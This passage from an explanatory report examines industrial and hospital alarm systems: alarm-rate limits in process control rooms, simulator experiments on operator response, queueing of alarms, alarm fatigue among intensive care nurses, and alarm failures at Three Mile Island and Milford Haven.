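| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | More than 100 | Definitely excessive; the operator will probably stop using the alarm system |

An average of one alarm every ten minutes adds up to 144 a day. With the 80/15/5 split, about 115 of those would be low priority, 22 medium and 7 high, so an operator on a 12-hour shift would see three or four high-priority alarms.

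IChemE Safety Centre defines an alarm flood as starting when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ending when the rate falls below five per ten minutes. A rate that hovers around ten therefore counts as one long flood rather than several short ones. The target is to spend less than 1% of the time in flood, or about seven hours a month. The Centre notes that its targets suit large process plants with a central control room and that other industries need to adjust them.

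### What plants actually record

*Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) describes a survey of alarm systems commissioned by HSE. Reising and Montgomery put the survey's average alarm rate at about five per ten minutes, at least two and a half times the "manageable" rate. The survey led to EEMUA's guide.

Reising and Montgomery then collected alarm records from 37 operator consoles for the Abnormal Situation Management consortium, an industry group that includes refining and petrochemical companies. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, with a median of 1.77. About a third of the consoles met the target of fewer than one alarm per ten minutes, and about another quarter were in the "manageable" band.

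Alarm rates were much higher during upsets. Only two of the 37 consoles never had more than 20 alarms in ten minutes, and those two may have had no serious upset during the months recorded. The other 35 had ten-minute periods with 31 to 50 alarms, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. A later article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing attributes the 31-to-50 figure to HSE's survey, but it comes from this one. Chemical Engineering's *understand cure high alarm rates* describes rates in the hundreds per ten minutes, lasting for hours, as common.

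The difference between 5 and 2.3 doesn't prove that the industry improved. Companies in the consortium mostly supplied data from their better consoles, because those had records readily available. But the averages included upsets and shutdowns, which the companies had no practical way to remove, so the rates during steady operation were lower than the averages.

Reising and Montgomery also describe companies' attempts to reduce their alarm rates. At one site, newer units had been through rationalisation, a review of every alarm to decide whether the plant needs it and at what priority. Older units of the same type, which had hardly been reviewed, had average alarm rates up to seven times as high, even though only the newer units had a complete shutdown during the period. Another site cut its average rate by about a third through rationalisation while the number of configured alarms rose by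 nearly 20%. This can happen because a few nuisance alarms often produce much of the total. A third site cut its average rate by about 75% in six months by tracking down such alarms, but it still had alarm floods after major upsets.

Reducing the number of alarms also has drawbacks. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms to a tenth of their number, and companies struggle to do this without leaving operators less aware of the state of the plant. Stanton argues in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that alarm reduction has been less successful than people expected because it deprives operators of information. This is a good reason to keep the information available on a display after its alarm is removed.

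### Students and operators on a simulated pipeline

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and control-system vendors, paid for the Louisiana experiments because it doubted that anyone had tested the limits. Using a realistic simulation of a liquid pipeline, the researchers recorded how long people took to acknowledge each alarm and to respond to it, and whether they responded correctly. They also compared a chronological alarm list that showed priority by colour with a list grouped by priority.

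| | Students | Working operators |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39 | 25, from pipelines and refineries |
| Length of each run | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Alarms per ten minutes | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | 15, 20, 25, 30 |
| Priorities (high, medium, low) | A third each | 5%, 15%, 80% |
| Response clearly slower | At 20, compared with 10 or fewer | At 30, compared with 25 |
| Grouping by priority | About 40% better at 20 alarms | Slightly better, not significant |

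Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control*, reports the student experiment. Each participant completed ten scenarios, one for every combination of rate and list. Performance was almost the same at the tested rates from one to 10 alarms in ten minutes, then fell sharply at 20. At that rate, the students answered the higher-priority alarms faster by neglecting the low-priority ones. The experiment tested no rates between 10 and 20, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range.

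The students' flat results up to ten alarms in ten minutes agree with EEMUA's limit for the first ten minutes after an upset, which is also about ten. Strobhar told Automation World that the results seemed to contradict EEMUA, which rates ten alarms in ten minutes as "very likely to be unacceptable". But that rating applies to a long-term average in steady running, whereas the students worked for ten minutes at a time.

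The first experiment also tested students rather than operators, used runs of only ten minutes, and had as many high-priority alarms as low-priority ones, unlike real plants. The second experiment, reported in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), addressed all three problems by having 25 operators work through one-hour runs with the recommended split of priorities. It also used higher alarm rates. Operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, according to *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, written for Chemical Processing by Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who led the research. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a queue began to build up. The operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

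Buddaraju tested the lowest rate, 15 alarms, only with the list in time order and the highest, 30, only with the grouped list, so the display could account for part of the difference in results. It probably doesn't explain the slowdown at 30, because operators were, if anything, faster with the grouped list.

The operators also repeated part of the student experiment. They were about as fast as the students at ten alarms in ten minutes and about twice as fast at 20, so experience mattered mainly at the higher rate.

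It's less clear why grouping helped students so much more than operators. The operators may have needed less help. Strobhar and Harvey favour another explanation, that the operators had few important alarms to pick out. Only 5% of the operators' alarms were high priority, or one or two in every 30, while the students had six or seven among their 20. The experiments differed in both the people and the split of priorities, so they can't separate the two explanations.

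A further experiment supports some form of grouping. In *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, Datta (2014) gave 31 participants one of three alarm lists, with 10 or 20 alarms arriving in ten minutes. A revised version of the grouped list produced the fastest and most accurate responses. A list in time order is still useful because it shows which alarm came first, which can point to the cause. Two vendors in the consortium, ABB and Emerson, were considering a list that stays in time order at low alarm rates and regroups by priority when the rate rises.

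### How a queue forms

A queue grows when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, one arrives every 20 seconds. If each takes 26 seconds to handle, the operator finishes about 23 in ten minutes and leaves seven unhandled. After an hour at this rate, about 40 are waiting.

That calculation is correct only if the operator spends all 26 seconds working on the alarm. The 26 seconds could instead run from when the alarm sounds to when the operator responds, which would include any time the alarm spent waiting. Chemical Processing does not say which. Automation World reports that the researchers in the student experiment measured the time taken to start corrective action, which would normally include waiting.

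The two readings imply very different queues. If the response times include waiting, the average number of open alarms is the average response time divided by the average gap between alarms. At the lowest alarm rate, that is 19 ÷ 40, or about 0.5. At the highest, it is 26 ÷ 20, or 1.3, so an operator would typically be handling one alarm and sometimes have another waiting. Unless the average excludes unanswered alarms, a backlog of 40 is inconsistent with this reading, because the average wait would be several minutes.

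Strobhar and Harvey's explanation is that operators had to spend more time assessing new alarms and that low-priority ones backed up. This fits the first reading better, but the measure used with the students fits the second. So there is good evidence that a queue began at about 30 alarms in ten minutes, but not of how long it grew.

Queues can also form before the operator runs out of time, because alarms don't arrive evenly. Suppose that each alarm takes exactly 20 seconds of work (an invented figure), that alarms arrive at random, and that the operator answers them in order. If s is the handling time and t is the average gap between alarms, the average wait in the long run is

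wait = s² / 2(t − s)

| Alarms per ten minutes | Average gap | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 seconds | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 15 | 40 seconds | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 25 | 24 seconds | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 30 | 20 seconds | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 10 alarms to 15 adds only 5 seconds to the average wait, while going from 20 to 25 adds 30 seconds. Researchers could easily miss the small increases at low rates and then find a sudden deterioration, even though the operator never became slower at the work.

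The same arithmetic may explain why experience made a noticeable difference only at the higher alarm rate. With ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator who needs 20 seconds per alarm would take 25 seconds to respond, including the wait, and one who needs 24 seconds would take 32. With 20 alarms in ten minutes, they would take 40 and 72 seconds. Experienced operators could therefore have responded twice as fast without handling each alarm twice as fast.

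How much a delay matters depends on the process. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* includes the principle that an alarm should come early enough for the operator to carry out the response before conditions get worse. A minute's delay is harmless when a tank will take an hour to overflow, but not when a compressor will be wrecked in 30 seconds.

### Whether the limits are conservative

Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the EEMUA and ISA limits are "conservative", since operators coped with well over ten alarms in ten minutes for an hour. They add that the operators had nothing else to do. The experiments therefore measure the most alarms anyone could handle, and Strobhar and Harvey say that alarm-rate limits mean little unless the operator's other work is also stated.

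Other evidence suggests that operators often take longer to handle an alarm than they did on the simulated pipeline. In an earlier study, Reising and two colleagues used video of operators handling upsets in simulator training to estimate that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Research on workload suggests that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the time. At that workload, an operator could handle about one alarm a minute, which is the existing limit for upsets.

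The table applies the same 80% ceiling to each handling time. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the operator spends five minutes in every ten on other work, such as adjusting the process and talking to people in the field.

| Time per alarm | Alarms per ten minutes with no other work | With five minutes of other work |
|---|---|---|
| 19 seconds | 25 | 9 |
| 26 seconds | 18 | 7 |
| 49 seconds | 10 | 4 |

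On these figures, a limit of ten alarms in ten minutes leaves ample time if the alarms are quick to handle and the operator has no other work. The limit is about right if alarms take 49 seconds each and leave no time for other work, but too high whenever other work takes half the operator's time. If the published 19 and 26 seconds include waiting, the true handling times are shorter and the limit looks somewhat safer.

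*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control* (2015), the journal version of the student experiment, recommends no more than one alarm a minute. The Chemical Engineering article is more cautious. It says operators can possibly respond to ten alarms in ten minutes, but only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple, such as one that calls for starting a spare pump.

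There is a stronger case that the much lower limit for steady running, one or two alarms in ten minutes, is conservative, at least on speed. Operators answered 15 alarms every ten minutes for an hour. But the IChemE Safety Centre allows ten minutes for the whole response to each alarm, and the operators' 20 seconds was only the time they took to start a corrective action. The participants also knew that another alarm was always coming, and they did not have to notice one after a quiet hour or keep up the pace for a 12-hour shift.

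A low limit for steady running also helps guard against unnecessary alarms, regardless of how many an operator can handle. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators don't really need alarms when the plant is stable. A console that produces five alarms every ten minutes on a calm day is therefore probably producing many that require no action, and operators will learn to ignore them. So the experiments are a weak reason to relax either limit, though they do show that exceeding ten for a few minutes need not overwhelm an experienced operator.

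### When too many alarms are "high"

Priority levels help during an alarm flood because operators can leave the low-priority alarms until later, as both groups did on the simulated pipeline. This works only if most alarms are low priority. Guy (2016), in *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard's limit, which would be 25 to 30% of all alarms if the limit is 5%. Guy's work is an undergraduate dissertation covering two companies, so it doesn't show how common this problem is.

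Suppose 30 alarms arrive almost together, each takes 26 seconds to answer, and one is far more serious than the rest. The operator answers the high-priority alarms first but cannot tell which of those matters most, so takes them in arbitrary order.

| Alarms marked high | Average delay before the operator starts on the most serious |
|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 13 seconds |
| 8 of 30 | 1 minute 31 seconds |
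| All 30 | 6 minutes 17 seconds |

When an operator faces 30 alarms and two are high priority, the operator can decide which to handle first almost entirely from the labels. If eight are high priority, the operator also has to read those alarms to choose among them, which the labels were meant to make unnecessary. If all 30 are high priority, the labels don't help the operator choose.

The 80/15/5 split gives the operator about 0.9 bits of information per alarm, compared with 1.6 if the three levels were equally common. This measure treats every distinction as equally useful, but during a flood an operator mainly needs to know which few alarms to answer first.

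There is no evidence that 5% is exactly the right share. In Stanton's experiment, people picked out target alarms from a stream equally well whether the targets made up 2, 6 or 10% of it. Detection did depend on whether the alarms came every one, four or eight seconds. This suggests that cutting a plant's high-priority share from 10% to 5% helps little if the alarms still arrive every few seconds. The experiment didn't cover shares as high as Guy's, and it tested only detection, which is easier than deciding which of several alarms to deal with first.

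The top level tends to fill up because engineers usually set priorities one alarm at a time. Anyone who rates an alarm too low may be blamed for an accident, while the harm from rating it too high is less visible, because it makes all the other high-priority alarms stand out less. The IChemE Safety Centre therefore advises reviewing the whole set together when the distribution is far from the target, and warns that changing priorities alarm by alarm can make the problem worse. It adds that a large share of top-priority alarms means either that the priorities are wrong or that the plant is "grossly unsafe".

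Even if the configured alarms have the right mix of priorities, the alarms that sound may not. An alarm that chatters, switching on and off repeatedly because a reading hovers around its threshold, counts once in the list of configured alarms but may sound hundreds of times in a shift. If it is high-priority, it can fill the top level by itself. It is better to repair the sensor, or adjust the alarm so that small fluctuations no longer set it off, than to lower the alarm's priority. Lowering the priority would hide the problem and mislead the operator when the alarm is real.

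## Alarm fatigue in hospital wards

Guidance for process plants allows an operator about one alarm every ten minutes. One intensive care bed can produce more than that, and a nurse often looks after two. Nurses respond to many of these alarms minutes late or not at all. Observations of nurses at work suggest that much of the delay has causes other than exhaustion from the noise, although people use the term "alarm fatigue" to explain this behaviour as well as to describe it.

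### How many alarms sound

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013. The units treated 461 patients, and the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. About 85% appeared only as text on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about 1.3 every ten minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear about 2.6 every ten minutes from those beds alone, a rate that would count as possibly over-demanding in a process plant.

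Some patients set off far more alarms than average. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) set off 211 alarms an hour for six days, counting silent ones. About 15,000 of these alarms were for the irregular rhythm and another 15,000 were for a high heart rate. The high heart rate alarms occurred because the patient's heart was beating 130 to 135 times a minute and the limit was 130.

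Drew's total covers only monitors, so it probably understates how many alarms a nurse hears. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms in 40 hours in a coronary unit, and 199 of them came from infusion pumps, ventilators and other equipment. According to Edworthy and colleagues, in practice different problems usually trigger the same general alarm sound instead of the separate melodies in the older standard, and most alarms repeat after about a minute. A nurse who hears the sound again has to work out whether the first problem is continuing or a second has begun.

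Newer counts vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, or about 40 an hour. That is five times Drew's rate for audible alarms but below Drew's rate of 53 an hour for audible alarms and silent messages combined.

Children's wards also have high alarm counts. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* describes a study that filmed 100 children on one ward for a total of 551 hours. Their monitors produced 11,745 alarms, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), or about 21 an hour for each child. A nurse with three such patients would get more than ten alarms in ten minutes, which would count as an alarm flood in a process plant. These children may not be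 typical, since *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports up to 152 alarms per patient per day outside intensive care, or about six an hour.

### How many alarms are true, and how many matter

Four nurse scientists on Drew's team checked whether 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm were true or false. They could examine more of the heart's electrical signals than the bedside screen displays, along with blood pressure and oxygen traces. They found 88.8% of the alarms to be false, and when two of them judged the same alarm, they agreed 95% of the time. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest were too.

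| Alarm | Number | False | Sound at this hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping) | 158 | 32% | Three beeps, repeated |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% | Three beeps, repeated |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast abnormal rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% | Three beeps, repeated |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% | Two beeps |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (abnormal beats at an ordinary rate) | 4,361 | 95% | Two beeps |
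| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow abnormal rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% | Two beeps |

The sounds indicate an alarm's priority but little about how likely it is to be true. Across these six alarm types, about 18% of three-beep alarms and 7% of two-beep alarms were true. Reliability also varied widely among the three-beep alarms. About two-thirds of ventricular fibrillation alarms were true, compared with about one in eight ventricular tachycardia alarms.

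Many true alarms needed no treatment. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the remaining 168 were for episodes that reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Roughly one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300, true or false, was for an episode long enough to treat.

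*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) distinguished false alarms from correct but unimportant ones. The researchers called an alarm valid if it correctly reported a child's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In a children's intensive care unit, 76% of alarms were valid but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, the figures were 39% and 1%.

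The shares also differed by alarm type. In the intensive care unit, 39% of low-oxygen alarms were actionable, but only 1% of heart rate alarms were. On the ward, 87% of the 266 heart rate alarms were valid, but none was actionable. Better sensors would do little to reduce these alarms, because the readings were mostly correct and the alarm limits were set wrongly.

This distinction helps explain why studies report such different shares of false alarms. *Coping strategies* cites one study in which 15.3% of alarms were false and another in which only 16.9% correctly identified a change in the patient or a fault in the machine.

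### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues also tested whether nurses respond more slowly after many non-actionable alarms. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, with up to six cameras in each room. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or to look in through a door or window. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

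The table gives the response times in minutes. The modelled figures come from a curve fitted to all the response times in each group.

| Non-actionable alarms in two hours | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, median | Ward, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

The pattern is clear in intensive care, although the top group contains only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median response time was lowest in the group with the most alarms, but the modelled time still rises because the slowest responses became much slower. A quarter of responses in that group took longer than 58 minutes, compared with 18 minutes in the group with the fewest alarms.

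The study was too small to adjust for other differences between the children or the nurses. For example, a restless toddler with a parent at the bedside might set off dozens of harmless alarms and also give the nurse little reason to hurry. The nurse would then be slow because of the toddler's situation rather than the number of alarms. The researchers also preferred patients with high alarm rates and filmed only on weekdays during the day. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said this made them respond faster.

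The later study of 100 children, by Bonafide and others, took several of these factors into account at once and found no effect of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours on response times. Healio gives the adjusted median response times for the factors that did have an effect.

| Factor | Faster group | Slower group |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Any other: 10.4 minutes |
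| Patients per nurse | One: 3.5 | More than two: 10.6 |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 | A year or more: 8.8 |
| Child's earlier alarms | Some needed intervention: 5.5 | None did: 10.7 |
| Child's care | Complex care service: 5.3 | Other: 11.1 |
| Family in the room | Absent: 6.3 | Present: 11.7 |

This result weakens the case that a recent run of needless alarms slows ward nurses down. The later study did not cover intensive care, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding there.

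Nurses in a Dutch neonatal unit also responded selectively to alarms. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) analysed over 5,000 critical alarms from ten premature babies in private rooms. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, slow-heartbeat alarms had about 1.5 times the odds of a response, and ventilator alarms had about a third of the odds. Nurses were more likely to come for babies with acute problems such as sepsis than for those with chronic lung disease.

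Most of these alarms were brief, which helps explain the response rate of 26%. Half of the low-oxygen alarms stopped within ten seconds and half of the slow-heartbeat alarms within six, often before a nurse could have reached the room. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every 20 seconds that an alarm lasted. Waiting a few seconds can therefore help nurses judge whether an alarm needs a visit, since one that stops by itself often doesn't. Nurses could also look at a handheld device or a central screen before going to the room.

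Researchers also define a response differently. Joshi and colleagues required a visit within 90 seconds, while *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* counts an alarm as ignored only after five minutes. A nurse who arrives after three minutes could therefore be recorded as failing to respond in the first study but not in the second.

### Three explanations for a slow response

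Edworthy and colleagues quote a definition of alarm fatigue as "sensory overload" that can desensitise staff and lead to missed alarms. Staff could also respond late because false alarms have eroded their trust, or because they sensibly decide to postpone a response. Desensitisation, distrust and deliberate postponement call for different remedies.

| Explanation | What slows the nurse | What should help |
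|---|---|---|
| Sensory overload | The number of alarms, whether true or false | Fewer sounds, even if the share of true ones stays the same |
| Learned distrust | Past false or unimportant alarms | A higher share of true and important alarms, even if the number stays the same |
| Sensible postponement | Another patient who needs care more | More nurses, or a way to check an alarm from a distance |

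In Philadelphia, nurses responded a little more slowly with each hour of the shift. Overload could explain this, but so could tiredness. Overload alone doesn't explain why nurses responded to lethal rhythm alarms in about a minute while hearing all the other alarms as well. It may still play some part, because the most serious alarms often repeat until someone silences them, which makes them harder to miss.

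The evidence for learned distrust is better. Nurses responded about twice as fast to a child whose earlier alarms had needed intervention, but a child who has already needed help is more likely to need it again. Nurses in their first year responded faster than the rest, as we would expect if distrust builds up over months, but experienced nurses may simply be better at judging which alarms can wait. In laboratory experiments, volunteers responded less often when most alarms were false and they had no way to check.

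Several findings suggest that nurses postpone some alarm responses. Nurses were slowest when they had more than two patients, and slower when a family member was present who could call for help. The hospital reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and interprets this as a sign that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. But that average comes from at most 50 alarms. The interpretation may also be partly circular, because a nurse who arrives at once can treat a problem that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the alarm then counts as actionable.

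On balance, distrust and postponement explain more of the observed behaviour than overload does. The two are hard to separate because a nurse who puts off responding to an alarm usually believes it is harmless. Bonafide and colleagues theorise that nurses use many of the factors in the table to make a quick, intuitive estimate of whether an alarm means a threat to life.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know where the nurse was and what they were doing when the alarm sounded, and what a remote screen showed. They would also need to count the alarms from all the nurse's patients. The 2015 study counted only the filmed child's alarms, which makes it a poor test of overload. Someone who doesn't know how the nurse responded should judge whether each alarm mattered.

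An experiment would be more convincing. A hospital could add a nurse on randomly chosen shifts without changing the alarms. If responses became faster, nurses had probably been postponing them. The hospital could also remove mainly false alarms on some shifts, and on others remove the same number without changing the share that are true. Responses should improve equally on both sets of shifts if the cause is overload, but only on the first if it is distrust. Because the second change would suppress some true alarms, it would be ethical only in a simulator or with alarms that nobody needs.

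Important alarms are also rare, which makes such research expensive. The Philadelphia researchers recorded 50 actionable alarms in 551 hours, so collecting 500 would take about 5,500 hours. Joshi and colleagues cite a cost of more than $300 to record and analyse each hour of video, so the total would exceed $1.6 million. They cut their own costs by using a small computer that took a picture every five seconds.

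### Reducing the number of alarms

In Drew's records, the heart rate of the patient with atrial fibrillation stayed just above the alarm limit of 130. Raising the limit to 150 would have removed most of that patient's high heart rate alarms.

Delays can also remove many alarms. In one 16-bed cardiac unit, monitors gave 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart trace that can indicate poor blood supply to the heart muscle. Doctors take this change seriously only if it lasts at least a minute. A one-minute delay would have removed the 91% of these alarms that ended sooner.

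Delaying an alarm is riskier when the danger develops quickly. In the Dutch unit, monitors already waited until a baby's oxygen had been low for ten seconds before sounding an alarm. Waiting another ten seconds would have removed about half the alarms that sounded when no nurse was in the room. But Joshi and colleagues cite research linking low-oxygen episodes of more than a minute with later death or disability in very premature babies. A nurse therefore needs most of that minute to reach the room and act.

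Duplicate alarms can also be cut. The monitors in Drew's study could measure heart rate from the ECG, the oxygen sensor and an arterial line, and each measurement could set off its own alarm. A separate rhythm alarm for a slow heartbeat used the same lower limit as the heart rate alarms. One episode of slow heart rate could therefore set off four alarms that all called for the same response.

Hospitals can also reclassify alarms so that fewer sound. The manufacturer's default for accelerated ventricular rhythm was a silent message, but the San Francisco hospital had changed it to two beeps. Guidelines call for no treatment of this rhythm, and none of its 4,361 alarms accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest. Restoring the default would have silenced a third of the rhythm alarms that Drew's team judged, but only about 1% of all audible alarms. A hospital needs many such changes to make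 a ward noticeably quieter.

These estimates come from records, so they show how many alarms would disappear but not whether nurses would respond better to the rest. Studies of actual programmes have found modest improvements at best. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that nurses dealt with effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after the programme. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting it, and then treating the cause or telling a doctor. Even after the programme, nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off more than half the alarms without taking these steps.

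In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) studied two Israeli intensive care units that transferred authority to set alarm limits from doctors to nurses and trained the nurses to use it. Observers recorded 435 alarms before the change and 288 after it, and counted even a glance towards the monitor as a response. The response rate rose from 65% to 69% in the children's unit, which could easily be chance, and stayed at 50% in the adult unit. The researchers set out to measure staff behaviour and opinion, not a fall in the number of alarms or any effect on patients.

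The response rate is a poor measure of success because some alarms need no response, as with air traffic controllers' unanswered conflict alerts. It would be better to measure how quickly nurses reach patients who need help, and how many dangerous events trigger no alarm once the limits are widened.

*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) compared 62 nurses who received a reminder as part of an existing alarm programme with a control group of 53. The control group helps to rule out other causes of a change. The study's stated aims concern nurses' performance and alarm fatigue, not patients' health.

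*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications, eight of which reported primary work. Benefits varied between studies, and combining several measures was not clearly better than using one. The review found little direct evidence on whether nurses watched patients more effectively afterwards, or whether improvements lasted. Removing unnecessary alarms is still sensible, but the evidence that it makes patients safer is weak.

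### What nurses say and what they do

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 75 to 79% of intensive care nurses reported stress and sleep disturbance related to alarms. These problems matter for the nurses' health, whether or not they slow responses to alarms.

Two large surveys compared nurses' alarm fatigue scores with their answers about themselves and their work. Ali and Alharbi (2024), in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, questioned 216 nurses in two Saudi hospitals, and Li, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Exploring the factors influencing alarm fatigue in intensive care units nurses*, questioned 597 in 12 Chinese hospitals. Such surveys can't show what causes the fatigue, because exhausted nurses may both notice more alarms and give more negative answers. The scores also don't measure how quickly nurses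 respond to alarms.

Self-reports and observed behaviour often disagree when researchers collect both. After the change in Israel, 90% of the nurses in the children's unit and 75% in the adult unit said they were more confident about setting limits, yet their observed response rates hardly changed. The nurses may have been right about their confidence, but their answers are not evidence that the programme improved responses, because setting limits and responding to alarms are different tasks.

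In the Dutch unit, most nurses considered critical alarms clinically relevant and did not think they were slow to respond. Yet no nurse came within 90 seconds for about three-quarters of the alarms that sounded in rooms with no nurse present. These findings are compatible if nurses use alarms to keep track of a baby's condition. Only 23% said they went straight to the room, and most first looked at their handheld device and considered the baby's history.

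Many of the Dutch nurses also said they responded faster when parents were in the room, but the nurses filmed in Philadelphia were slower when family members were there. The hospitals differ in many ways, so the Dutch nurses may be right about their own unit, but confirming it would require timing their responses.

Nurses can value monitoring even when few alarms matter. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, nurses considered monitors necessary for 83% of the children observed. The Dutch nurses also wanted to keep the "yellow" alarms, one level below critical, even though they typically did not respond to them. These alarms are status information, and Joshi and colleagues suggest showing them only on screen, which would remove one category of sound from the ward.

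## What accident investigations show

Most of the alarms that nurses leave unanswered turn out not to matter. Accident investigators, by contrast, start with a disaster and work back to what the operators saw, heard and believed. Some of the alarms they describe were lost among hundreds of others. One was a horn that pilots mistook for a different warning, and another was a light that nobody saw. Investigators have also examined an airliner whose crew worked through a long series of warning messages and landed safely.

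### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps in a reactor's cooling system stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, more than a third of the system's capacity.

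The operators cut back the emergency pumps that were adding water, because a gauge showed the level rising and they believed the system was getting too full. If they had left the pumps running, or closed a backup valve to stop the leak, the accident would have stayed minor.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission that investigated it found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Other alarms were already lit before the accident, and a shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 lit in the control room.

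*Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) reports a separate study of the control room that the US nuclear regulator paid for. The researchers built a full-size model of the control panels from 280 photographs, and the crew who had been on duty led them through what each person did in the first 150 minutes. The alarm tiles were not colour-coded or ordered by priority, and many were hard to read. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see about a quarter of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. The operators had made 800 changes to the labels. Malone and colleagues concluded that the operators' errors came from poor equipment design, presentation of information, procedures and training, and not from any deficiency in the operators.

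The operators' central mistake was misreading the valve, which they did because its light depended on the power supply and not on the valve's position. The light would have misled them even if no alarms had sounded, though the flood of alarms probably made the mistake harder to discover. The commission addressed both faults, recommending instruments that show the actual position of valves and computer displays that pick out the measurements that matter in an accident.

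It is also hard to tell how much the alarm layout contributed. Displays on three parts of one panel failed 91% of the applicable design criteria, but this doesn't show which failures caused an error. Malone and colleagues judged the panels more effective at Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, two plants of about the same age whose designers had planned the panels around the operators, but neither plant's crew had faced the same accident.

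### Milford Haven

Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, also had wrong information about a valve. On 24 July 1994 the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Liquid therefore built up in a part of the plant that the operators believed was draining. Their screens gave no overview of the process, which might have shown that more was going in than coming out. They tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and it exploded about five hours after the first disturbance.

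In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one about every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms equally and worked at 19 seconds per alarm, the fastest average pace on the simulated pipeline, they would have needed about 44 minutes. HSE lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes because it made the operators' response less effective.

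The final alarm flood occurred partly because the plant was already badly out of control and many readings had crossed their limits. Fewer alarms in those 11 minutes would have helped the operators find the important ones, but a clear alarm or a better display hours earlier would have helped more.

HSE's investigators recommended that operators be able to distinguish safety-critical alarms from the rest, and that plants limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. They did not specify that number, and the industry's alarm-rate limits came later. They also said that the safety of a plant should not ultimately depend on someone responding to an alarm.

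### One horn for two conditions

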